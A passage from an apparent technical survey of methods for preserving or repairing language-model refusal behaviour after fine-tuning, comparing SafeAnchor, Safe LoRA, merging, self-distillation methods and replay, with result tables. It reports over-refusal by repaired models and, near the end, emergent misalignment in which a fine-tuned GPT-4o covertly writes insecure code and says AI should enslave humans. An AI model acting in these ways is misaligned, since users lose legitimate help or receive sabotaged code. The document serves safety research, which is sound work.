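EWC scored 52.1 after the first three subjects. SafeAnchor also starts from Fisher information, but it uses the matrix's main directions and not only its diagonal, so it can account for weights that act together. It repeats these steps for each subject:

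1. Estimate the Fisher matrix for each LoRA layer from 500 public examples, which include both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts. Keep the directions V that account for 90% of the total, about eight per layer.
2. During training, remove the part of the task gradient g that lies in those directions: g′ = g − VVᵀg. In layers with low total Fisher information, restore some of it.
3. Add a small KL penalty on the same 500 examples.
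4. Test refusal on 200 other harmful prompts. If it has fallen by more than 5%, train for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data.
5. Estimate the directions again and merge them with the old ones.

Removing the gradient produced most of the safety improvement. After three subjects, it raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. Restoring part of the gradient in less sensitive layers improved both, to 82.4 and 60.8. The additional safety gain is odd, since a looser constraint shouldn't protect better. The full method reached 85.2 on safety and 61.4 on the tasks.

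Without step 5, the safety score was 80.1. This is some of the more direct evidence for Springer and colleagues' claim that the sensitive directions change as a model trains, which weakens a fixed constraint. A deployer who uses EWC over several rounds should therefore re-estimate the Fisher values before each one.

The combined score makes it hard to tell how much refusal SafeAnchor preserved. A fall from 91.4 to 85.2 could mean a loss of 6.2 points on each of the three tests, or 18.6 points on refusal and none on the others. The KL penalty uses the previous round's model as its reference rather than the original parent, which may contribute to the steady loss of about two points per subject. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that a longer sequence could eventually use up the directions still free for learning, although they saw no sign of this after five subjects.

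## Repairing a model after fine-tuning

If a fine-tuned model refuses less than the model it was fine-tuned from, the deployer can repair it without retraining from the start or using the developer's alignment data. One kind of repair edits the weights, usually by removing or shrinking part of the change that fine-tuning made. Another briefly trains the model again on outputs it produces when given an added instruction to refuse.

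### Projecting the update onto alignment directions

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed an early repair for models fine-tuned with LoRA. It treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the parent's: V = W_parent − W_base. This difference stands for what alignment changed.
2. Build a projection matrix C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by C keeps the part that lies in the directions of V and removes the rest.
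3. Compare the LoRA update ΔW = BA with its projection CΔW by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

Suppose alignment changed a layer along only the first of two directions, and the LoRA update is 0.3 along the first and 0.4 along the second. The projection keeps the 0.3 and drops the 0.4. The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so the projection would replace the update at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

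The repair takes no training and no safety examples, but it needs the base model. Hsu and colleagues report that a base model performed almost identically to an aligned model fine-tuned on harmful data. A deployer without the base model might therefore make a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers.

The projection has two problems. If V is a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity matrix and removes nothing, so a working version has to favor the directions that alignment changed most. The projection also ignores sign. An update equal to −V would turn the parent back into the base model, but the method would keep it because it lies entirely within the alignment directions and so has a similarity of 1. A low-rank update can still reverse part of V, though not all of it.

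The threshold also needs tuning for each model. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) reran Safe LoRA on four Llama and Qwen models and searched thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. For Qwen2, they built the projection once with the base model and once with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. Most of the projected updates were the same, and the choice of model mainly changed which threshold worked.

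### Merging with the parent

A simpler edit averages the fine-tuned weights with the parent's:

θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_parent + α θ_tuned.

In 2024, Farn and colleagues proposed a method for deployers who have no safety data: merge the fine-tuned model with the original by taking a weighted average of their parameters. This requires only the two sets of weights. If α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, then with LoRA, merging amounts to multiplying the low-rank update BA by α.

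Suppose that on some harmful request, the parent model's score for refusing is 2 points above its score for complying, and the fine-tuned model's is 1 point below. If these are the only two outcomes, the parent refuses 88% of the time and the fine-tuned model 27%. If the scores change in proportion to the weights, a merge with α = 0.5 has a refusal score 0.5 points above its compliance score and refuses 62% of the time. With α = 0.25, the difference is 1.25 points and the merged model refuses 78% of the time.

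Merging a fine-tuned model halfway back toward its parent may keep more than half of what it learned. If the task loss is shaped like a quadratic bowl with the fine-tuned model at the bottom, the merged model keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement, which is 75% for α = 0.5. The KL divergence from the parent grows roughly with α², so at α = 0.5 it would be about 25% of the fine-tuned model's. Real networks follow these approximations loosely, but trying a new α takes no training, so a deployer can test several values for both refusal and accuracy.

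Merging has the same weakness as a plain squared penalty, because it shrinks the changes the task needs along with the harmful ones. SafeMERGE tries to avoid this by merging only the layers whose updates depart from the alignment directions. It merges them with a safety-tuned model and not with the parent. Djuhera and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf instruct model was not a sufficient reference for Qwen2, in either Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE. A deployer whose parent refuses unreliably may have to train a safer copy first, perhaps on a few hundred of the parent's own revised refusals. (Other weight repairs restore only selected neurons, including some linked to honesty.)

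### Do the alignment directions contain only safety?

Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the difference between the parent and the base model contains much more than refusal. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the main directions of that difference have any special connection to safety.

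The researchers fine-tuned aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, and on a mixture that was 20% harmful. They then ranked the directions in V by how far alignment had moved the weights along them. The top directions accounted for about the same share of the mathematics update's size as of the harmful update's. Keeping only the part of each update in those directions preserved more of the mathematics skill than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harm.

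For models trained on the mixture, these are the results of keeping half of the directions. GPT-4o mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 61% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Top alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 | 75% | 1.60 |
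| Random directions | 64% | 1.57 | 75% | 1.48 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 | 81% | 1.96 |

Safe LoRA essentially keeps the alignment directions, which here left the model slightly more harmful than keeping random ones. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead removed the top alignment directions from the update, harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions.

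They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. If safety had its own directions, the alignment and harmful updates should share them, since one adds refusal and the other removes it. Instead, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In a second version, they replaced the alignment update with one from training base models on BeaverTails answers labeled safe, and it overlapped most with the mathematics update. This version is less convincing because many of those answers don't refuse, and Fang and colleagues found that adding them made Llama 3 less safe. But the results held for a model that learned safety through direct preference optimization.

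Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety can't be separated linearly from general learning, and that defenses based on safety-specific directions face fundamental limits. Their weight experiments support a narrower claim, that the largest differences between an aligned model and its base are not specific to safety. This weakens the rationale for Safe LoRA, AsFT and SafeMERGE's way of choosing layers. It matters less for SafeAnchor, CWAC and WSR-Tune, which use examples of refusal to find directions, because a direction can matter a great deal to refusal even if alignment moved the weights only slightly along it.

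Safe LoRA may still reduce harm because projection, like merging, makes the update smaller. A deployer can check whether the direction matters by scaling the original update down to the size of the projected one and testing both. If the scaled update performs as well, merging with the parent is the simpler choice.

The last experiment compared the model's internal states on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The main directions of variation overlapped, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. But two groups can vary in the same direction and still be easy to separate. For example, if one group of points is spread from −10 to 10 along a horizontal line at height 0, and another is spread the same way at height 1, they have the same main direction, but a line at height 0.5 separates them. The experiment is therefore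 compatible with the evidence from *Any-Depth Alignment* that internal states distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

### Training on refusals given under instruction

Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe for reasoning models that had become less safe as they learned to reason. It trains the model on its normal answers to harmless prompts and on the refusals it gives when told to refuse. A frozen copy of the model generates reasoning before each refusal, and a guard model discards unsafe responses. The training examples omit the instruction to refuse.

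The safety score again combines harm and over-refusal, so lower is better. Reasoning is average accuracy on four tests.

| Model | Safety score, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% → 29.7% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3% → 17.4% | 64.9% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% → 5.1% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% → 4.5% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2% → 42.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
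| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% → 29.5% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% → 19.1% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

In both families, the larger models improved by a larger proportion, perhaps because they kept more of their ability to refuse or because they follow the instruction better.

When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the harmless answers, the models usually became less safe. The 7B DeepSeek model's safety score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4%. The 8B model also became less safe, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. Qwen3-0.6B's safety score improved slightly, but its reasoning got worse.

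The instruction changes which safe answers the model gives, as well as how many. Suppose that without it, 8% of answers are refusals with an explanation, 2% are curt refusals, and the rest are harmful. With it, 45% are explained refusals and 45% are curt. The share of safe answers rises from 10% to 90%, but curt refusals go from a fifth of the safe answers to half. The KL divergence of the new mix of safe answers from the old one is about 0.22. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on this divergence. The limit depends on how unevenly the instruction raises the probabilities of different safe answers, and is about 0.45 in this example.

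### Scoring the model's own attempts

ThinkSafe trains on a fixed set of answers, which match the model less well as it changes. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, a method that uses answers the model generates during training. OPSA works like demonstration-conditioned self-distillation, but the teacher is a frozen copy of the model and receives an instruction in place of the demonstration. The instruction is to refuse when the request is harmful and to help when it is harmless. Training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher and the student, which is the model being trained, at each token of the student's answer.

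The deployer needs requests labeled harmful or harmless, but no stored answers. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's probabilities show what the student should have written at that point. On 500 harmful requests to Qwen3-0.6B, the student and teacher differed most in the first ten tokens of the answer and much less after the thirtieth, which fits the idea that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses.

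Fu and colleagues compared OPSA and ThinkSafe with prompts from the same source, training all the weights in both cases. Their safety score combines harm and over-refusal, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Safety, before | Safety, ThinkSafe | Safety, OPSA | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
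| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA improved safety more than ThinkSafe did, by 8.9 and 5.5 points on the two smallest models but only 0.3 on Qwen3-8B. Most of the repair came from what the two methods share, since ThinkSafe alone raised every model by at least 12 points. The combined score also does not fully reflect over-refusal. Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak before repair, 7.6% after ThinkSafe, and 20.8% after OPSA.

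OPSA's results against jailbreaks were mixed. Attacks that force the first words of a harmful answer never succeeded against the 1.7B and 8B Qwen models after OPSA. But against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request after each failure, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

Generating fresh samples takes a lot of computation. In Lee and colleagues' test on Qwen3-0.6B, a similar on-policy method took 37.2 hours and reached a safety score of 28.9% (lower is better), while ThinkSafe took about 3 hours and reached 29.7%. When they replaced ThinkSafe's ordinary loss on harmless answers with a KL penalty toward the original model, the score improved to 26.4% in about 3.5 hours. That version seems the better starting point for a deployer with limited hardware.

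### Teacher flip rate

OPSA can work only if the instruction makes the teacher safer than the student. Before training, Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction but safely with it.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and the instruction makes 45 of those answers safe. The flip rate is 45%, although the instruction corrected 75% of the failures. A model that answers only 10 of the 100 requests unsafely can't have a flip rate above 10%, so the rate is useful for comparing instructions on one model, but not for comparing models.

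Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions and trained with three chosen for their low, medium and high flip rates. Each run used only 96 harmful requests.

| Model | Flip rate | Safety score after training | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% / 71.3% / 77.5% | 64.2 / 81.9 / 84.4 | 0.3% / 24.8% / 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0% / 58.0% / 66.3% | 78.6 / 87.3 / 88.4 | 0.0% / 8.8% / 19.0% |
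| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 9.0% / 35.0% / 54.3% | 61.0 / 70.5 / 73.0 | 4.1% / 16.6% / 16.5% |

In all three models, instructions with higher flip rates had better safety scores. With only three instructions per model, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six in a single model, but is unlikely to occur by chance in all three. The last column contradicts Fu and colleagues' statement that over-refusal did not increase with the flip rate. The increase is not surprising, because the strictest instruction forbids even a safer or educational version of the answer. A deployer should also measure how often the instructed teacher refuses harmless requests, rather than choosing an instruction by flip rate alone.

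### Weaker supervision late in an answer

The flip rate measures how a teacher behaves when it starts the answer itself. In OPSA, the teacher instead judges text the student has already written, and even an instructed teacher tends to accept that text after a long stretch of compliance.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher rescue rate in *EOPSA*. The student writes the first part of an answer to a harmful request, the instructed teacher finishes it, and the rate is the share of finished answers that are safe. The rate fell sharply as the student's part grew longer. They therefore limit the student to the longest of three lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the rate is at least 75%, and measure it again every 50 training steps. The limit for Qwen3-1.7B started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50, once the model had become safer.

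When the same model was trained with fixed limits, its share of safe answers, averaged over four tests, rose from 80.3% with a limit of 32 tokens to 85.1% with 512, then fell to 82.8% with 1,024. The adjustable limit gave 86.1%. Late supervision seems to hurt safety, but a fixed limit of 512 tokens avoids most of the problem.

Choosing which tokens to train on made more difference. Many of the largest disagreements between teacher and student came from style changes that the instruction caused and had nothing to do with safety. EOPSA keeps only tokens where the disagreement concerns risk, intent or a change of course, such as where the student would write "Then" and the teacher "But". This left about 7 tokens per answer instead of 654. Together with the adjustable limit, this selection raised the share of safe answers to 91.2%, compared with 83.5% for the unrestricted method, and slightly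 improved reasoning.

However, safety tokens aren't cleanly separated from other tokens. Training only on function words and punctuation still raised the share of safe answers from 54.4% to 75.6%. Over-refusal also remained a problem. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B refused 14.6% of harmless requests after EOPSA, up from 1.4%.

### Shorter and less varied answers

Giving a teacher model safety instructions may also change how it writes. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, a written set of safety principles (a constitution). They then used the instructed model to teach a copy without the principles, the student. The student's score on one safety test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But when judges compared the helpfulness of its answers with that of the original model's, the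 student won only 25.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 50 questions and found that the student model's answers had become much shorter and much less varied. When asked about training elephants for circus acts, the original model described the methods and explained why experts consider them abusive, but the student declined to help and offered information about elephant welfare instead.

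Wen and colleagues trace the change to the teacher, whose answers had already become short and cautious under the principles. They argue that the direction of their KL divergence made it worse, since KL(student‖teacher) strongly penalizes answers the teacher would rarely give. Reversing the direction can't solve the problem alone, though, because the divergence is zero only when the student matches the teacher, whichever direction is used. When they added a term in the other direction, helpfulness recovered to 45.9%, but the safety score fell back to 68.5%.

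Their solution, COPSD, first retrains the teacher to follow the principles without becoming terse. It trains on the original model's own answers and on safer answers that frontier models draft and the original model rewrites. With this teacher, the student won 81.3% of the helpfulness comparisons and 77.8% of the safety comparisons on the same benchmark, compared with 25.0% and 64.5% for the simpler method. A deployer who has only the original model can produce the first kind of answer but not the second. Leaving out the original model's own answers lowered the student's score on a test of mathematics with images from 72.7% to 64.6%.

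These experiments used image-and-text models, and OPSA and EOPSA use different directions of the divergence, so the loss may be smaller with them. Neither reports how varied the answers are. A deployer can check this by sampling several answers to the same harmless questions before and after the repair.

### When the teacher no longer recognizes harm

ThinkSafe and OPSA both assume that the damaged model can still refuse when told to. Fu and colleagues expect smaller gains when later training has overwritten more of a model's safety knowledge.

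Suppose the student refuses a request 20% of the time and the instructed teacher refuses it 95% of the time. The divergence of the teacher from the student is about 1.34, which provides a strong training signal. If the damaged teacher refuses only 25% of the time, the divergence is about 0.007, so training could reach almost zero loss and leave the model nearly as harmful as before. ThinkSafe's failure would be easier to notice, because the guard model would reject most of the teacher's answers and leave few examples to train on.

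A model may also refuse because it was instructed to, without recognizing harm. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the instruction with the lowest flip rates (9% to 19% of requests) told the model never to comply with harmful prompts, but left it to decide whether a prompt was harmful. The other two instructions stated that the request was harmful, and their flip rates were 35% to 78%. Those instructions were also longer and stricter, so stating the harm may not explain the whole difference, but some of the flips may reflect obedience rather than any remaining judgment about harm.

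A model that only obeys could learn to refuse the requests in the repair data without learning which new requests to refuse. A deployer can check for this by instructing the damaged model to refuse only harmful requests, then giving it harmful requests mixed with similar harmless ones. A model fine-tuned on harmless data may well pass, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that recognition of harmful requests largely survives such training. The deployer has less reason to expect a pass if the fine-tuning data was contaminated.

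### The untouched parent as teacher

The deployer also has the parent model, and the new fine-tuning can't have damaged its ability to recognize harm. Guo, Ma and colleagues repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat using the original model's probabilities, which shows that the parent can work as a teacher. Their result doesn't show that the parent works better than an instructed copy of the damaged model.

The parent model seems the safer teacher for harmful requests, especially if the fine-tuning data was contaminated. The deployer can give it the refusal instruction too, which would correct some of its own unsafe answers. The parent is a poor teacher for the new task because it wasn't trained on it, so the deployer can use a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model for task prompts and other harmless requests. With LoRA, both teachers can share one set of base weights. The deployer switches the low-rank addition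 off to get the parent, and switches a saved copy of it on to get the fine-tuned model.

Before training, the deployer can collect the harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answers unsafely and count how many each of the two possible teachers refuses. The parent's disadvantage is that its answers may differ more in style from the fine-tuned model's. Lee and colleagues found that refusals from a different model family damaged reasoning, but a parent and its fine-tuned copy should be much more alike than models from different families.

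Updating the teacher during the repair is riskier. Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps, with no limit on length or choice of tokens. The share of safe answers rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

A teacher aligned in the usual way may also pass on the fragility of its safety behavior. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, trained copies of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small base model, with different teachers and then fine-tuned each student on GSM8K. One teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safety during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Another had learned it only after pretraining, as most models do.

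| How the student learned safety | Harmful response rate before GSM8K | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinarily aligned teacher, student's own samples | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, teacher's samples | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Safety-pretrained teacher, student's own samples | 0.2% | 5.2% |

All four students looked safe at first, but only the last stayed fairly safe. The benefit was smaller for students from another model family. After GSM8K training, Llama-3-8B's rate was 11.9% with the safety-pretrained teacher and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. The benefit also disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful. Shang and colleagues started from base models rather than damaged ones, but their results suggest that a repair based on an ordinary parent will survive further fine-tuning little better than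 the original alignment did.

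## Methods tested side by side

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on models and data they chose, so a deployer can't use their figures to rank the methods. Alssum and colleagues compared six ways to preserve refusal on the same model, and Kaczér and colleagues compared several defenses against emergent misalignment. A study from October 2026 repeats part of Alssum and colleagues' comparison using publicly available safety examples.

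### Six methods on one aligned model

Alssum and colleagues aligned the Llama-2-7B base model with 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 GSM8K problems, 5,000 film reviews or 10,000 Python coding tasks. They averaged the harmful response rate over three sets of requests, using Llama-Guard-3 as the judge.

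Half of the methods are new to this report. A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of each task update that would raise the loss on them. Refresh Learning trains on stored refusals along with the task data, and takes a small, noisy step to unlearn each batch before learning it. MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of two changes from the base model: the aligned model's or the fine-tuned model's.

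| Method | Safety data used in fine-tuning | Harmful, GSM8K | Harmful, film reviews | Harmful, code | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Examples to estimate importance | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | None, but needs the base model | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
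| A-GEM | Stored examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Dark Experience Replay | Stored examples and logits | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh Learning | Stored examples | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The three methods with the lowest rates all used real safety examples from the data that had taught the model to refuse, 250 for GSM8K and film reviews and 500 for code. The 0.5% rate for Dark Experience Replay therefore doesn't show what a deployer can achieve without that data. There doesn't seem to be a published test of the method using examples generated by the parent model instead.

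Learning without Forgetting cut the rate after GSM8K training from 66.0% to 2.7%, a better result than one would expect from a penalty computed without any harmful requests. The method matches internal states, which hold much more information than the output probabilities, so it may restrict the rest of the model more tightly than a KL penalty on the same prompts would. Its GSM8K accuracy was 1.6 points below that of Dark Experience Replay, a difference of only eight of the 500 test problems.

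The model is a reason for caution because its refusals may be more fragile than those of Meta's chat model. The 250 stored examples may also represent most of what such a model learned about safety, while a commercial developer's alignment covers far more.

EWC was the least consistent method, with rates from 1.6% to 44.8% depending on the task. Bach and colleagues also got uneven results with it, reporting a harmful response rate of 17.4% in one case and 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

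### Contaminated data and a suspicious match

Alssum and colleagues also replaced part of the task data with harmful requests and harmful answers. They tried three levels of contamination for GSM8K. Lisa, in the table below, is an earlier defense that also trains on safety examples.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
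| Learning without Forgetting | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Dark Experience Replay worked well even with few stored examples. When 10% of the data was harmful, its rate was 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250. A-GEM did much worse at this level of contamination than on clean data, and its rate rose from 0.9% to 16.6%.

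Learning without Forgetting appears to be unaffected by 10% harmful data but to collapse at 20%. The 10% result may be a reporting error. In the paper's main tables, the method's harmful response rates are the same with clean data and with 10% harmful data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%). With ordinary training on the film reviews, the rate rose from 6.2% to 78.3%. Judging by the task scores, both Learning without Forgetting versions also solved exactly 102 of 500 GSM8K problems and classified exactly 945 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, and only their code scores differ.

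The most likely explanation is that someone copied results from one table into the other. The separate GSM8K comparison, which gives 2.8% for clean data, doesn't show which figures are right. If the true rates at 10% are higher, the jump at 20% is less abrupt.

The method's formula does not obviously explain such a jump. When the task data contains harmful requests, the penalty applies to those requests too, so it should give some direct protection. Doubling the share of harmful examples doubles both the harmful training and the penalty that opposes it. Alssum and colleagues suggest that distillation becomes hard to optimize when the data differs greatly from the teacher's training data, but this should already cause some trouble at 10%.

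The comparison also covered Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on GSM8K, apparently with 10% harmful data. Learning without Forgetting gave harmful response rates of 12.5% on Mistral and 11.1% on Gemma, compared with 7.1% and 4.0% for Dark Experience Replay. Learning without Forgetting also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%. These results make it a poor choice for a deployer who suspects that the fine-tuning data is contaminated.

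### Over-refusal without a baseline

The same researchers tested the models trained with 10% harmful data for over-refusal, using three sets of harmless requests that sound harmful. After GSM8K training, the average refusal rate was 1.3% with ordinary training, 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting, 14.4% with Dark Experience Replay and 18.0% with Lisa. The order was much the same after training on code.

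Learning without Forgetting seems to offer the best balance, but these results come from the models whose harmful response rates are in doubt. The comparison also leaves out the original aligned model, before fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay is designed to copy that model, so its 14.4% could mean either that the original model was already overcautious or that the method made it overcautious.

### Public examples in place of the developer's

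Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, included that baseline and used a setup closer to a deployer's. They started from two released chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their store held 500 WildJailbreak examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless requests written to look harmful, with helpful answers. They kept only requests that the parent model already handled correctly, and saved its logits for each stored answer.

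The researchers then trained each model on Python code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. The study's main contribution is to test two uses of the store separately: ordinary replay of the answers and the logit matching used in Dark Experience Replay. The table shows averages over three task orders. OR-Bench-Hard is a much harder test of over-refusal than XSTest.

| Added to ordinary training | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, XSTest refused | Mistral, OR-Bench-Hard refused | Llama 3, harmful | Llama 3, XSTest refused | Llama 3, OR-Bench-Hard refused |
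|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, before training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Nothing | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Logit matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Logit matching kept both models close to their parent models. Llama 3 stayed as safe as it had been and still refused about three-quarters of the hard harmless requests. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The very low rates of harmful answers that Alssum and colleagues report for the same method probably depend on a parent that was already very safe. For a deployer whose parent model reliably refuses harmful requests, the Llama 3 result is the best evidence so far that logit matching works without the developer's data.

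Replay made both models much safer than their parents, but it also greatly increased over-refusal. The safety gain is surprising because Fang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that examples the model already handled safely did little good. One difference is that the stored refusals here came from WildJailbreak, not from the parent. Another is that whenever a training batch contains stored examples, their average loss counts as much as the average loss on the task examples, while Fang and colleagues give it a weight of about 0.11. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not vary this weight, and a lower one might reduce the over-refusal.

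Making harmless requests half of the store helped somewhat. Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, but its harmful response rate rose by one to six points. The test combined both uses of the store and covered two task orders.

None of this showed up in the task scores. Mistral's average score on code, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. A deployer who checked only task performance and harmful requests would have chosen replay and missed that the model now refused two-thirds of the hard harmless requests.

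Task order also mattered a great deal with ordinary training. After training on science questions, Llama 3's harmful response rate was 10.4% when that task came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. A deployer who plans several rounds of training can't judge the risk of each round by testing it separately.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran Safe LoRA on the finished models. With a threshold of 0.5, it lowered Llama 3's harmful response rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised refusal of OR-Bench-Hard requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. It didn't help Mistral at that threshold, but in one task order, raising it to 1.0 lowered Mistral's harmful response rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the parent model's. They did not tune the threshold for each model, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Safe LoRA.

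A deployer who checked a model's internal states instead of its answers could misjudge its safety. The researchers measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, and compared it with the parent model's. In Mistral, the cosine similarity was 0.98 after logit matching, 0.72 after replay and 0.74 after ordinary training. Although the scores for replay and ordinary training were almost the same, the replay model answered 1.0% of the harmful requests and the ordinarily trained model answered 69.6%.

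### How narrow training causes emergent misalignment

The contaminated data above taught a model to comply with harmful requests, but bad answers to harmless requests can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to harmless questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending violence or crime. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

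When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, training on the same code did not cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content. A model that learns to slip security holes into a customer's code seems to learn something general about how an assistant treats people.

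This is a practical risk for a deployer who buys or scrapes task data. Subtly bad legal or medical advice contains no harmful requests, so a filter for such requests would miss it.

### Defenses against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice as training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4o mini scored each answer to 24 open-ended questions for alignment and coherence, both on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

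They compared these defenses, among others:

- A KL penalty toward the parent on the training data, with λ = 0.1.
- Feature matching, which penalizes differences from the parent's internal states at every fifth layer, also on the training data.
- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests from a public dataset. The amount was 5% of the training data, or about 270 examples.
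- Interleaving with parent-written answers, which uses requests from the same dataset but has the parent answer them.
- Selected interleaving, which picks the answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The first four data columns give the share of misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. The last two concern the model trained on bad legal advice.

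| Defense | Code | Law | Medicine | Security | Incoherent answers | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Feature matching | 3.6% | 26.8% | 20.2% | 24.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| Interleaving | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
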